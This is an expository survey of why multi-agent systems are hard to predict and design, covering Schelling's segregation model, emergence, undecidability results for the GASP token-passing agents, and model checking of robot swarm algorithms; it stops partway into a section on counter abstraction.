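# Limits of formal prediction and design in complex multi-agent systems

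## Specifying and predicting a system of interacting agents

Many systems consist of agents that follow their own instructions and affect one another, such as robots in a warehouse, trading programs in a market, or households in a city. The group can behave in ways that nobody wrote into any of the agents, which makes such systems hard to predict and to design for a particular result. There is disagreement about how hard this is, and about whether the difficulty is fundamental or could be overcome with enough effort.

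An agent is a unit, such as a program, a robot or a trader, that acts on local information by its own rule. A warehouse robot that steers by its own sensors is an agent. A multi-agent system is several agents that affect one another, directly or through a shared environment. Fifty of those robots form a multi-agent system when they share aisles and get in each other's way. System-level behaviour is what the agents do together, described without reference to any single agent. A traffic jam in the aisles is an example.

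A specification states precisely what a system must do, separately from the program that does it, such as "no two robots ever occupy the same square of floor". Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, for instance by proving that the steering rule never lets two robots enter one square. Validation means checking that the system does what people want in the conditions where they use it, for instance by having the robots fill real orders for a week. The warehouse could pass verification and fail validation if its fifty robots never left their separate starting squares, because they would never share a square but would also fill no orders.

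*Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) uses parcel delivery to show how a specification can be wrong. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, makes it easy to specify that a parcel "eventually" arrives. This is too weak, because the customer wants the parcel reasonably soon. It can also be too strong, because a closed bridge may make delivery impossible whatever the system does. Proving that a system meets its specification is therefore useful only to the extent that the specification correctly describes what the system should do.

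### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, gave the standard example of a group that does what none of its members set out to do, and it can be worked through without a computer. He placed 70 households, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in a line in random order. Each household is content if at least four of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own kind. Households near the ends have fewer neighbours and want half of those to match. The discontented households take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest point where half its neighbours would match it and squeezing in between two others. No household tries to guess what the others will do.

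The preference is mild, since every household would accept an even split, and a line of alternating stars and zeros would satisfy everyone. On the random line, 26 of the 70 households are discontented at the start. Their moves change the neighbourhoods they leave and join, and after the first round eight households are newly discontented. A second round settles them. The line is then six solid blocks averaging about 12 members, 81.5% of all neighbours match, and 30 households have no neighbour of the other kind. Counting itself, each household wanted its own kind to outnumber the other by at least five to four in its neighbourhood, and the average household got a ratio better than five to one.

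Schelling then placed 138 counters on a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving the other squares vacant. A household's neighbours were now the occupants of the eight squares around it, and each household again wanted at least half of them to be like itself. The average share of zeros among a zero's neighbours rose from 53% at the start to about 83% at the end, and the share of stars among a star's neighbours rose from 46% to about 80%. When households wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. Separation rose steeply as the demand increased from about 35% to 50%.

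NetLogo, a free tool for simulating agents, includes a well-known computer version of Schelling's model called *Segregation*. Each agent moves unless at least 30% of its neighbours share its colour, and the average agent ends up with about 70%. Schelling got less separation by hand with a slightly higher threshold. Rounding may explain part of the gap. An agent with eight neighbours needs three of its own colour to reach 30%, while Schelling's rule of "about one-third" accepted two. The rules for moving also differ, and Hayes (2013), who reviewed the mathematics of the model, found that small changes in those rules have major effects.

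Schelling's model does not explain how American cities came to be divided. It leaves out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and Schelling acknowledged that his own mechanism might rank third behind those two as a social concern. The model is useful here because its result surprises people even though everything about it is known, including a rule that can be stated in one sentence and the absence of hidden influences.

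### Emergent behaviour, weak and strong

Emergent behaviour is system-level behaviour that arises from interactions between agents but is not specified in any agent's rule. The blocks on the line are emergent because the rule covers only an agent's eight neighbours. Schelling also noticed an emergent side effect on a board where the stars were choosier than the zeros. The stars ended up more densely packed, with about 17% of their territory vacant compared with 37% for the zeros, although no household had any preference about crowding.

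Philosophers use the word "emergence" for two quite different claims. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it is derivable from the rules of the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step after step until the answer appears. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run. (It doesn't. It settles after 1,103 steps.)

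Strong emergence is the claim that some properties of a whole cannot be derived from its parts, even in principle. Bedau criticises the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole influences its parts in a way that does not come from anything the parts are doing. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic". He also points out that defenders of strong emergence kept citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old, which suggests that research on it was no longer active.

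Engineers don't need to settle that dispute. Robots and trading programs run on rules that a computer executes, so anyone with the complete rules, the exact starting state and a record of every outside input could in principle replay the system and see what it does. In practice, the replay may take as long as the original run, and nobody has the exact starting state. Weak emergence is enough to cause both problems. Engineers still have to run the system, whichever account of weak emergence is right. Some philosophers, including Wilson, whose objection *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports, hold that it is only a fact about what people can work out. Bedau insists that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps.

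A more recent definition starts from what the designer wanted. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a specification as a test that behaviour either passes or fails. The designer has a global specification, F*, for the whole system. But the agents see only their own surroundings, so the designer has to break F* up into local specifications F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ, one for each agent, and something usually gets lost on the way. Emergence, on this proposal, is behaviour for which

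F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ is true and F* is false,

where ∧ means "and". Every agent does what its own specification requires, and the combined system still goes wrong.

Their example has two rooms joined by a door, with an agent in each room whose target is in the other. Each agent correctly plans its shortest path as if it were alone. But the agents start at equal distances from the door, so they reach it at the same moment and stay there until the program stops the run after 30 steps.

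This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of emergence, because it covers only departures from what somebody wanted. Nobody wrote a global specification for Schelling's households, so the definition does not apply to their blocks. A swarm that pleasantly surprises its designer would not count either. Altmann and colleagues also assume that F* is correct, though they concede that in practice it may not be. Still, the definition fits the engineer's worry well. Winikoff repeats Lou Mazzucchelli's remark that systems with emergent behaviour are "the equivalent of a specification that says 'surprise me'".

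### Three routes to a prediction

To learn how a line of households will end up, someone can prove it from the rules, infer it from statistics, or run the system and look. People have tried all three on the segregation model and learned different things from each.

Running the model gives a complete answer for one starting arrangement and one order of moves, but it is little help in predicting the result of another. When Schelling replayed his board from the same start but moved the counters in a different order, the share of households with no unlike neighbour went from about 40% to two-thirds. In every simulation Hayes ran with NetLogo's version, agents that demanded more than about 75% like neighbours never settled. They kept moving and the colours stayed mixed, an outcome every agent disliked. Hayes was still wary of generalising, since a much larger grid might behave differently.

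Schelling ran repeated trials, each starting with a new random line of 70 households, and found that the households usually end up in five to eight blocks, most often six, with a typical size of 12 households. These results can be used to predict the likely number and size of blocks in a new line, but not their positions. The prediction also depends on the new line resembling the earlier ones in every way that affects the outcome.

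A proof came four decades later, in 2012, when Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg analysed a version in which the households form a ring with no vacancies, as Hayes recounts. Each household looks at its own site and the w sites on either side, 2w + 1 in all, and wants at least half of them to match its colour. Unhappy households of opposite colours swap places at random. In an unbroken run of w + 1 households of one colour, each household can see the entire run, so at least w + 1 of the 2w + 1 sites it sees match, which is a majority. None of these households will ever want to move, so the run is permanent. Brandt and colleagues call such a run a firewall, and showed that firewalls of both colours are very likely to form on both sides of any given site. A growing block therefore soon meets a firewall of the other colour and stops. The swapping eventually ends, and the length of a typical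 block grows no faster than w² as w increases, however large the ring.

No amount of simulation could have established that last clause. A second group, Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, then mapped the other thresholds. Below about 0.353, the ring hardly changes from its random start. Between 0.353 and one-half, it separates into blocks longer than those at exactly one-half, and above one-half each colour gathers into a single block. The lower threshold is very close to the 35% at which Schelling saw separation rise sharply on his board, but the two models differ enough that this may be a coincidence. The proofs rely on simplifying the model to a ring. When Hayes wrote, nobody knew whether any of them would extend to a plane, where the border between two blocks can have any shape.

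The ring result also shows that Bedau's definition should be applied with care. Bedau explicitly makes weak emergence depend on whether a shortcut to simulation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Before 2012, someone could reasonably have cited the limited size of the blocks as a case of weak emergence, something only simulation would reveal, but there turned out to be a shortcut. Failure to find a shortcut is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, and the claim that none exists needs its own argument.

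Predictability also depends heavily on what one is trying to predict. Fromm argues in *On Engineering and Emergence* that one can often predict what kinds of behaviour a complex system will show but not when or where, much as one can forecast tomorrow's weather and the general character of next summer but not the weather on a given day in between. In the segregation model, for example, the number of blocks is fairly predictable, but their positions depend on the order in which agents happen to move.

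### Design as the inverse problem

Predicting a system of interacting agents means working out how the whole system will behave from the rules its agents follow, whereas a designer starts with the desired behavior of the whole and has to find rules for the agents that will produce it.

Lowering the households' threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 makes them more tolerant but also makes the blocks longer, which works against a planner who wants the ring to stay mixed. Kleinberg explains in Hayes's article that at 0.5, small firewalls form early and keep the larger blocks from spreading, while at a lower threshold there are fewer of them. The planner has to set the threshold below 0.353 before tolerance helps. Asking for integration directly is not an easy fix either. When Schelling gave his households an upper as well as a lower limit on like neighbours, the board needed far more moves to settle, and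 it seemed that more households might never be satisfied.

One also cannot simply infer the rule from the result, because different rules can produce much the same result. In another of Schelling's trials, households wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care how many of the other kind they had. The board ended up about as segregated as when every household had insisted that half its neighbours be of its own kind. A small change to one rule can also produce a very different result.

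Unlike that planner, who has one number to choose and a theorem to consult, most designers of multi-agent systems have many choices to make and no such theorem. Fromm notes that the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of states, elements and rules, and he cites Edmonds and Bryson for the view that formal design methods are insufficient for such systems. Altmann and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own field: one can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but not work back from a joint goal to the right individual actions. In one version of their experiment, they got their two agents through the door by changing the penalty for steps in different parts of the rooms, so that the two paths were no longer equally long. But they devised that repair for a deadlock they already knew about.

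Two questions apply to any system of interacting agents, such as a robot swarm or a stock market. The first is which of the three routes can predict the system, and what exactly it predicts. The second is whether anyone can work out rules that will produce the behaviour they want without trial and error.

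## Agents that pass tokens: what no general method can decide

To support the view that formal design methods are insufficient, Fromm cites *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (Edmonds and Bryson, 2004). Edmonds and Bryson proved that no method can, in every case, produce a program that meets a given specification, or check whether a finished program meets one. They also described a multi-agent system whose rules fit in a short paragraph but which can carry out any computation. As a result, many questions about what the system will do cannot be answered by any general method.

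A "method" here is anything a computer program could carry out. The Church–Turing thesis is the assumption that this covers every step-by-step procedure. A question is undecidable if no single method gives the right yes-or-no answer in every instance, although particular instances may still be easy.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. A program that counts down from 100 to zero will stop. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

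Suppose a program H could always predict correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. We could then use H to build another program, D. Given the number of any program, D uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own number as input. D loops for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When D receives its own number, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no program can do what we supposed H could.

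Edmonds and Bryson credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper. That is the usual attribution, though *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) questions it.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. A program still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever. There cannot be a general formula for how long to wait, because anyone who had one could determine whether any program stops by running it for that long.

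### From a specification to a program

Both 2004 proofs rely on what Edmonds and Bryson call limited halting problems. If every program is given a number, the limited halting problem LHₙ is to determine whether each program numbered up to n will stop on each input up to n.

For any particular n there are only n² combinations of program and input, each with a yes-or-no answer, so a table of n² ones and zeros can hold all the answers. When n is 2, for example, the table has four entries and can be filled in sixteen ways, one of which is right. A program that looks up entries in a table is about as simple as programs get, so for every n there is a simple program, PHₙ, that solves LHₙ, whether or not anyone knows which table is right.

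The proof also needs a specification, SHₙ, that says what PHₙ must do. Anyone can find out whether program x, given input y, stops within t steps with the result z, by running it for t steps. Gödel showed that a formula of ordinary arithmetic can express any property that a program can settle in this way. If h(x, y, z, t) is the formula for this one, the specification is

∃z ∃t h(x, y, z, t) ∧ x ≤ n ∧ y ≤ n,

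where ∃ means "there is some". The table must have a 1 wherever there is some number of steps t after which program x stops on input y, and a 0 everywhere else. The formula sets no limit on t. It is also easy to write, since only n changes from one specification to the next.

Now suppose there were a translator T that turned every specification into a program that met it, whenever such a program existed. Anyone who wanted to know whether program x stops on input y could proceed as follows:

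1. Take the larger of x and y and call it m.
2. Write down the specification SHₘ.
3. Use T to turn SHₘ into the program PHₘ.
4. Look up the entry for x and y in that program's table.

This would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so T cannot exist. Each specification in the series has a tiny program that meets it, but no method can produce all of these programs.

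### Checking a finished program

No general method can check whether a program meets its specification, although checking looks easier than programming. Suppose a checker C could do this for every program and every specification. We could then use C to find out whether any program x stops on any input y, which no general method can do. Taking m as before, we would generate every possible table of m² ones and zeros. There are 16 of them when m is 2, 512 when m is 3 and about 10³⁰ when m is 10. We would run C on each table in turn until we found one that meets SHₘ, which must happen because the list includes the correct table, and then look up x and y in it.

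That would again solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist either. The search would be too slow to be practical, but the proof only requires that it end.

### Agents that give and test

Neither proof involves agents, so Edmonds and Bryson invented GASP systems ("Giving Agent System with Plans"). Each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans. At every time step, each store gains one token and each agent carries out one plan. A plan consists of any number of "give" instructions, possibly none, followed by a single test. A "give" instruction moves one token from the agent's own store to a named agent, or does nothing if the store is empty. The test checks whether a named agent's store is empty, and the result determines which of two plans the agent carries out at the next step.

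These agents can imitate a register machine, an idealised computer whose memory is a few registers, each holding a whole number of any size. Register machines can compute anything that any computer can, even with only two kinds of instruction. The first adds 1 to a register. The second subtracts 1 from a register, unless it already holds zero, and then jumps to a stated instruction if the register holds zero. In all other cases, the machine goes on to the next instruction.

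In the GASP version, one agent stands for each register, and its store holds the register's number. Another agent serves as a dump for unwanted tokens. Each register agent has one plan for every instruction in the program, and all the register agents carry out the same-numbered plan at the same time. Because every store grows by one at each step, an agent keeps its number unchanged by giving one token to the dump. It adds 1 by giving nothing away and subtracts 1 by giving away two. An agent whose number was zero has only the new token to give, so it ends at zero again, as the subtraction rule requires. (The full construction has one more agent, which gives away its token at every step and so always stands at zero, but addition can do without it.)

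Edmonds and Bryson give no worked example, but this short program adds the number in register 2 to the number in register 1:

1. Add 1 to register 1.
2. Subtract 1 from register 2. If it now holds zero, go to 4.
3. Subtract 1 from register 3. If it now holds zero, go to 1.
4. Stop.

Register 3 is always zero, so instruction 3 sends the machine back to the beginning every time. GASP agents cannot stop, so in plan 4 each register agent gives one token to the dump and selects plan 4 again. The numbers then stay the same.

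The paper does not state the order of events within a step. The imitation works if all the stores grow first, then all the agents give, and then all the agents test. On that assumption, 2 + 2 goes like this, with each row showing the stores at the end of the step:

| Step | Plan | Tokens given by agents 1, 2, 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Dump | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
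| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

In step 5, agent 2's store grows from one token to two, and the agent gives both away. All three register agents then test agent 2's store, find it at zero and go to plan 4, with the answer in agent 1's store. The order matters because if agent 1 had tested before agent 2 gave its tokens away, agent 1 would have found two tokens and gone to plan 3, while agent 2 went to plan 4.

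The published construction seems to contain a small error here. When the program subtracts from one register, the paper has the agents for the other registers test their own stores instead of the store that is changing. In step 2 above, agent 3 would then find its own store at zero and go to plan 4 without the others. The error is fixed if every agent tests the same store, and the result still holds.

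The same recipe turns any register program into a GASP system. The number of agents depends on the number of registers, and the number of plans depends on the number of instructions. Neither increases when the numbers being added are larger. GASP systems can therefore compute anything a computer can, so no method can tell, for every GASP system, whether the agents will ever reach an idling plan such as plan 4.

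### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to properties of the function a program computes, meaning its output, if any, for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can determine for every program whether that program has the property.

The proof works the same way whatever the property. If a method could recognise every program that squares its input, we could use it to find out whether any program A stops on input i. We would write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares every number if A stops on i, and runs for ever if A doesn't. The method would therefore solve the halting problem.

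A computer can answer questions about a program's text by reading it. The Open Logic Project, an open-source logic textbook, gives the examples of whether a program has more than 22 lines and whether it contains a "while" statement. But no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever output an even number.

Edmonds and Bryson miss this distinction when they apply the theorem to any collection that includes some but not all GASP systems. The systems with more than ten agents form such a collection, and we can decide whether a system belongs to it by counting its agents.

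If we treat the starting stores as the input and agent 1's store when the agents begin to idle as the output, the theorem still implies that no general method can tell whether a GASP system adds its two numbers correctly, ever finishes with exactly 100 tokens in agent 1's store, or computes the same function as another GASP system. But questions with a time limit remain decidable. For example, running the system for a thousand steps shows whether agent 1 will hold 100 tokens at some point in that time.

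### How much the proofs rule out

The programs in the checking proof are lookup tables, whose behaviour is easy to predict. All the difficulty lies in the specification, which requires a table of answers to a problem that no method can solve in general. A lookup table also has no interacting parts, so this proof alone shows nothing about interaction. Such specifications are unlikely to be wanted in practice, although, as Edmonds and Bryson would probably reply, almost all realistic applications need arithmetic, and any language that can express arithmetic can also express these specifications. The argument is stronger if the specification is simple, such as "the program eventually stops", and the programs are allowed to be complicated. Checking is still undecidable, by the halting problem, but the difficulty now lies in the programs. The GASP result makes this version of the argument apply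 to agents.

It is still a rather odd multi-agent system, because the register agents never give one another tokens and they work through a shared program in lockstep. In effect, the construction divides an ordinary computer among several agents. Questions about it are undecidable because questions about computers are, and a single program with enough memory would be just as hard to predict. The construction also shows only that some GASP systems are this hard to predict, and a typical one may or may not be. The likely reply is that Edmonds and Bryson were trying to show how simple the rules can be without making the system predictable, and one construction is enough to show that.

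Edmonds also studied GASP systems that nobody had designed in detail, breeding them by artificial evolution for a chapter in *Engineering Self-Organising Systems* (2005), edited by Brueckner, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues. In each generation he ranked the systems, discarded the worst third, and replaced them with randomly altered copies of the better ones. Starting with 24 systems of ten agents, each with five plans, he looked for systems whose stores changed in a pattern that took a long time to repeat. It took 366 generations to get a system with a period of more than 500 steps. When the agents had ten plans each, a similar population reached a period of more than 1,000 steps in only 24 generations. So complicated behaviour doesn't require careful construction. These patterns are still far from undecidable, though, since a computer can run 1,000 steps almost instantly.

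#### Unlimited stores

Undecidability in GASP systems depends on stores that can grow without limit, and no real machine has one. If the stores have a maximum size, the system has a finite number of possible states. Without outside input, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and then it repeats the same cycle forever. Running it until that happens answers any question about what it will do. Finite systems like this also allow model checking, which automatically verifies a model of the system by covering every state it can reach. Researchers have used model checking on robot swarms.

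Edmonds and Bryson mention in a footnote that some finite design problems are also infeasible. Ten agents, each with five plans and a store that holds 0 to 99 tokens, have 500¹⁰ possible joint states, or about 10²⁷. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 31 billion years to check them all. This obstacle differs from undecidability because a cleverer method may avoid checking most of the states. The adding system, for example, needs only a few lines of argument, however large its stores are.

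Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed that a language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time, can carry out any computation by continuing to generate text from its own output, without any change to the model. The model reads only a limited stretch of text at once, so the text it has already written serves as its memory. This text must be able to grow without limit, like the stores of the GASP agents.

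#### Proofs about particular systems

The theorems rule out a single method that works for every system, but they do not rule out proofs about particular systems. Suppose that in the adding system agent 1 starts with a tokens and agent 2 with b, where b is at least 1. Plans 1 and 2 together add one token to agent 1's store and remove one from agent 2's, and plan 3 changes neither, so the two stores still total a + b after each round. Agent 2's store reaches zero in round b, and the agents then go to plan 4 with agent 1 holding a + b. This proof covers infinitely many starting points and also shows that the sum takes 3b − 1 steps.

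The condition that b is at least 1 is necessary. If agent 2 starts with nothing, agent 1 still gains a token in plan 1 before anyone tests agent 2's store, and the system finishes with a + 1. It therefore does not meet the specification "add any two whole numbers, including zero", and watching it add 2 and 2 would not reveal the fault. Giving agent 2 an extra token at the start and testing its store before each addition instead of after would correct the fault.

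Edmonds and Bryson could reply that somebody had to think of this proof, and that nobody can count on finding one for a large system whose parts were written by different people. They point out that the full code of such a system may not be available. This is a reasonable worry about existing systems, but someone designing a new system doesn't have to verify whatever program they are given. They can write the program and its proof together, or accept a checker that never passes a faulty program but sometimes rejects a sound one. The theorem allows both, since it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program.

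One can also find a program for a particular job without a general method for writing programs. In the same chapter, Edmonds evolved GASP systems that had to move tokens to wherever simulated avalanches were piling up. He changed the problem after 100 generations and changed it back after another 100. The systems learned to cover the avalanches to some extent and adapted to both changes. He could measure their performance, but he had no proof that they would learn or adapt and no guarantee that they would meet a specification.

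The paper's conclusion goes further than its proofs. Edmonds and Bryson write that trying to mechanise programming is "doomed to fail except in the simplest of cases". The proofs show that any such method must fail in some cases, but they provide no way to estimate how many, or how simple a case has to be for the method to work. Edmonds makes a similar claim in the volume edited by Brueckner and colleagues and says that it accords with experience. Unlike a proof, that kind of support would need evidence about actual projects.

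One response is to build only systems that are simple enough to analyse. Wooldridge and Jennings advise using no more than ten agents, keeping each one simple and limiting communication between them. Edmonds and Bryson reject this advice because it would exclude the open and changing environments where people need multi-agent systems most. Limiting the number of agents also would not restore decidability. A few registers are enough for any computation, so questions about GASP systems with fewer than ten agents are already undecidable. Limiting the size of the stores does restore decidability, though the number of states may still be enormous.

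#### The "pure design approach"

Edmonds and Bryson criticise what they call the "pure design approach", which concentrates exclusively on the design stages of building a system. They admit that this is a "straw man" and that nobody relies on specification alone for anything but toy problems. They say their arguments apply to the extent that researchers overemphasise design. They cite an adage that programming is 10% design and implementation and 90% debugging, and complain that much of the literature on multi-agent systems neglects debugging. They may well be right, but undecidability is poor evidence for it. A field could neglect testing even if every question about its programs were decidable, and the undecidability of the general problem does not show how much testing a given warehouse needs.

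Their proposal to put more effort into experiments on finished systems is compatible with formal methods being useful. In *System Farming*, Edmonds (2008) accepted that formal design methods "may play a role" in managing complex distributed systems, but said that they have distinct limitations and that statistical methods have similar ones.

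## Robot swarms: proving a property for every number of agents

A fixed group of robots with limited memory, moving in a finite space, is like a GASP system whose stores have a maximum size. Questions about such a group are decidable, but the group may have far too many states to check. Designers usually also want a guarantee that still holds when somebody adds another robot. Researchers have worked on both problems for robot swarms, which are groups of simple and usually identical robots that cooperate without a leader.

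### Model checking

A model checker needs a property written in temporal logic and a finite model of the system, which lists its possible states and the steps between them. It determines whether the property holds on every path through the model from every starting state. If the property fails on any path, the checker produces one such path, called a failing trace. An endless path through a finite model has to revisit states, so the checker can present an endless failure as a loop.

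A simulation follows only one path at a time. De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2018) warn in *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* that a simulation can therefore miss rare cases that later cause a failure in real use.

*Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1983) gave an early verification algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the model. But the model itself grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem researchers call state explosion. If one robot has 200 possible states, two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million.

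The order in which agents act adds to the problem. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, imagine three traders who each carry out four actions in a fixed sequence, while the actions of different traders can mix in any order. Twelve actions can follow one another in 12! ways. Only one of the 4! ways of ordering each trader's own actions is possible, so we divide by 4! once for each trader:

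12! / (4!)³ = 34,650.

With one more trader and one more action each, the number of orders is 20! / (5!)⁴, or about 11.7 billion.

A model checker may have fewer states to examine than there are orders, because different orders can lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once. If the state depended only on how many actions each trader had completed, the smaller example would have 5³ = 125 states and the larger one 6⁴ = 1,296. But in a market the order of trades can affect prices, so many of the orders lead to different states.

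### A swarm that loses a robot

In 2005, Winfield, Sa and colleagues proposed that engineers use temporal logic to specify what a swarm should do as a whole, using a group of robots linked by short-range radio as their example. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied a model checker to the alpha algorithm in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012). Julien Nembrini had studied this algorithm as a way to keep such a group together.

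Under the alpha algorithm, a robot normally moves forward and regularly counts the neighbours within radio range. The robot turns back if the count falls below a threshold, α, which suggests that it is leaving the swarm. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

Dixon and colleagues put two or three robots on a square grid, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, whose opposite edges join up. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and detects robots in the eight squares around it. With α set to 1, a robot counts as connected if it detects at least one other. The property they checked was

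□◇conᵢ for every robot i,

where conᵢ means "robot i is connected", □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". A robot may lose contact under this specification, but it must always regain it eventually.

The result depended on how the model handled time. Dixon and colleagues first let each robot take any number of steps before another moved, as long as every robot kept getting chances to move. The property failed even for two robots, and it also failed when the robots took turns. When all the robots moved at once, the property held for two robots on every grid tested, but failed for three.

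Dixon and colleagues came to prefer the version with simultaneous moves, although they had expected the first version to be the most realistic because no two motors run at exactly the same speed. Real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check for neighbours several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react almost together. This argument is reasonable, but it makes even the positive result for two robots depend on a judgement about timing that model checking cannot provide.

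In the failing trace for three robots, robots 1 and 2 start one behind the other, both heading north. Robot 3 starts beside robot 1, the one at the back, and heads south. After one step it is two rows away from robot 1 and out of range, so it turns round and follows. But all the robots move at the same speed, so robot 3 stays two rows behind robot 1 for ever. Robots 1 and 2 still detect each other, which is enough when α is 1, so neither turns back. This cannot happen with only two robots, because if one loses contact, so does the other, and both turn round.

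Neither doubling the radio range nor raising α to 2 fixed the problem. With α at 2, the checker found a run in which all three robots end up travelling in the same direction and none has two neighbours in range. Model checking thus confirmed a weakness that Nembrini already knew of, which appears when a single link joins a robot or group to the rest of the swarm. Nembrini had designed an improved version, the beta algorithm, to overcome it.

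Every robot in these traces follows its rule exactly, so the failure is emergent in Altmann and colleagues' sense. RoboStar's *Alpha Algorithm* formally models one robot running the same algorithm, and its requirements concern only that robot, which could meet such requirements and still become separated from the swarm.

The specification would also count every robot as connected if a swarm of four split into two pairs that never met again, as Dixon and colleagues point out. Checking larger swarms would require a stronger property.

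Checking larger swarms was infeasible anyway. Three robots on the 8 by 8 grid, taking turns in a flexible order, have about 2.8 billion states, and some of the three-robot checks took several hours on a desktop computer. Simulation studies of the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots. The same counting method gives about 10¹⁰⁸ states for 40 robots on that grid, even if they all moved at once.

### One question about infinitely many swarms

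The parameterised model checking problem is to determine, from the rule that every robot follows, whether a property holds for swarms of every size. For any one size, a finite check can settle the question. If we checked one robot, then two, then three, we would eventually find a failure if there was one. If there was none, we would go on checking for ever, as if waiting for a program that never halts.

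In *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986), Apt and Kozen proved that no general method can determine whether a property holds for every number of agents, even when each agent has only finitely many states. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) describes the kind of proof that researchers now typically use, which relies on a two-register machine like the ones that GASP agents can imitate.

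The swarm has n + 1 agents. One is the controller, whose state records which instruction the machine has reached. Each of the other n agents is either idle or stands for one unit in one of the registers, so a register's value is the number of agents that stand for its units. The controller adds 1 to a register by turning an idle agent into a unit of that register, and subtracts 1 by making one of those agents idle again. The registers start at zero and n steps can add at most n units, so n agents are enough to imitate n steps of the machine.

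The property "the controller never reaches the stop instruction" holds for swarms of every size exactly when the machine never stops. If the machine stops after a thousand steps, for example, the property fails in a swarm with a thousand of these agents. A method that could always tell whether the property holds for every size would therefore solve the halting problem.

No single agent needs unlimited memory in this construction, because an unlimited number of agents provides it collectively. The obstacle also arises outside artificial examples. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) contains a similar proof for a formal model of fault-tolerant algorithms, which have to keep working when some of the computers running them malfunction.

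The construction requires the controller to detect when a register holds zero, and whether it can depends on how the agents communicate. If agents meet only in pairs, the controller can meet an agent that represents a unit, but it cannot confirm that none are left. Bloem and colleagues report that when any two agents can meet in this way, it is decidable both whether swarms of every size avoid a bad state and whether they keep returning to a good one. If an agent can instead broadcast to all the others at once, the first question remains decidable but the second does not. A designer who wants guarantees for every size therefore has a reason to choose pairwise communication.

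### Cutoffs

Some kinds of system have a cutoff, a size c such that a property which holds for every system up to size c also holds for every larger one. If we know the cutoff, we can prove the property for every number of agents by checking only the few systems up to that size.

Bloem and colleagues give the example of agents in a ring that pass round a single token, which carries no information, and may start their task only while holding it. Emerson and Namjoshi found that such rings have cutoffs between 2 and 5, depending on the property but not on what else the agents do. Checking rings of up to five agents can therefore establish whether such a property holds in a ring of a million. Small rings are enough because the rest of the ring affects an agent only by delaying the token, and the logic used to state these properties cannot express how many steps a delay lasts. If the token can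 carry a value, the question of whether a property holds for every ring size becomes undecidable again.

A cutoff can also depend on how many states each agent can be in. In one class of systems, an agent can make certain moves only when at least one other agent is in a particular state. If each agent has q possible states, checking systems of up to q + 2 agents is enough.

For any one system and property, a suitable cutoff always exists. It is the size of the smallest system that fails, or 1 if none fails. As with Edmonds and Bryson's lookup tables, the difficulty is identifying it, so a useful cutoff has to come from a proof about a whole class of systems or properties. Such a proof isn't always available, and *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) includes a case in which no single cutoff works for all properties of a certain kind.

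Researchers also have to tailor cutoff methods to each class of systems, as *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) notes. That report instead uses regular model checking to give what its authors believe is the first automatic solution to the muddy children puzzle for any number of children. In the puzzle, each child can see every forehead except their own and works out from the others' answers whether their own is muddy. The authors knew of no cutoff for the puzzle.

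### The alpha algorithm at any size

A swarm of three robots can lose one, but a larger swarm might stay together. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) try to answer this question for every swarm size at once. They assume that the robots are identical, that each has finitely many states, and that their number is not known in advance.

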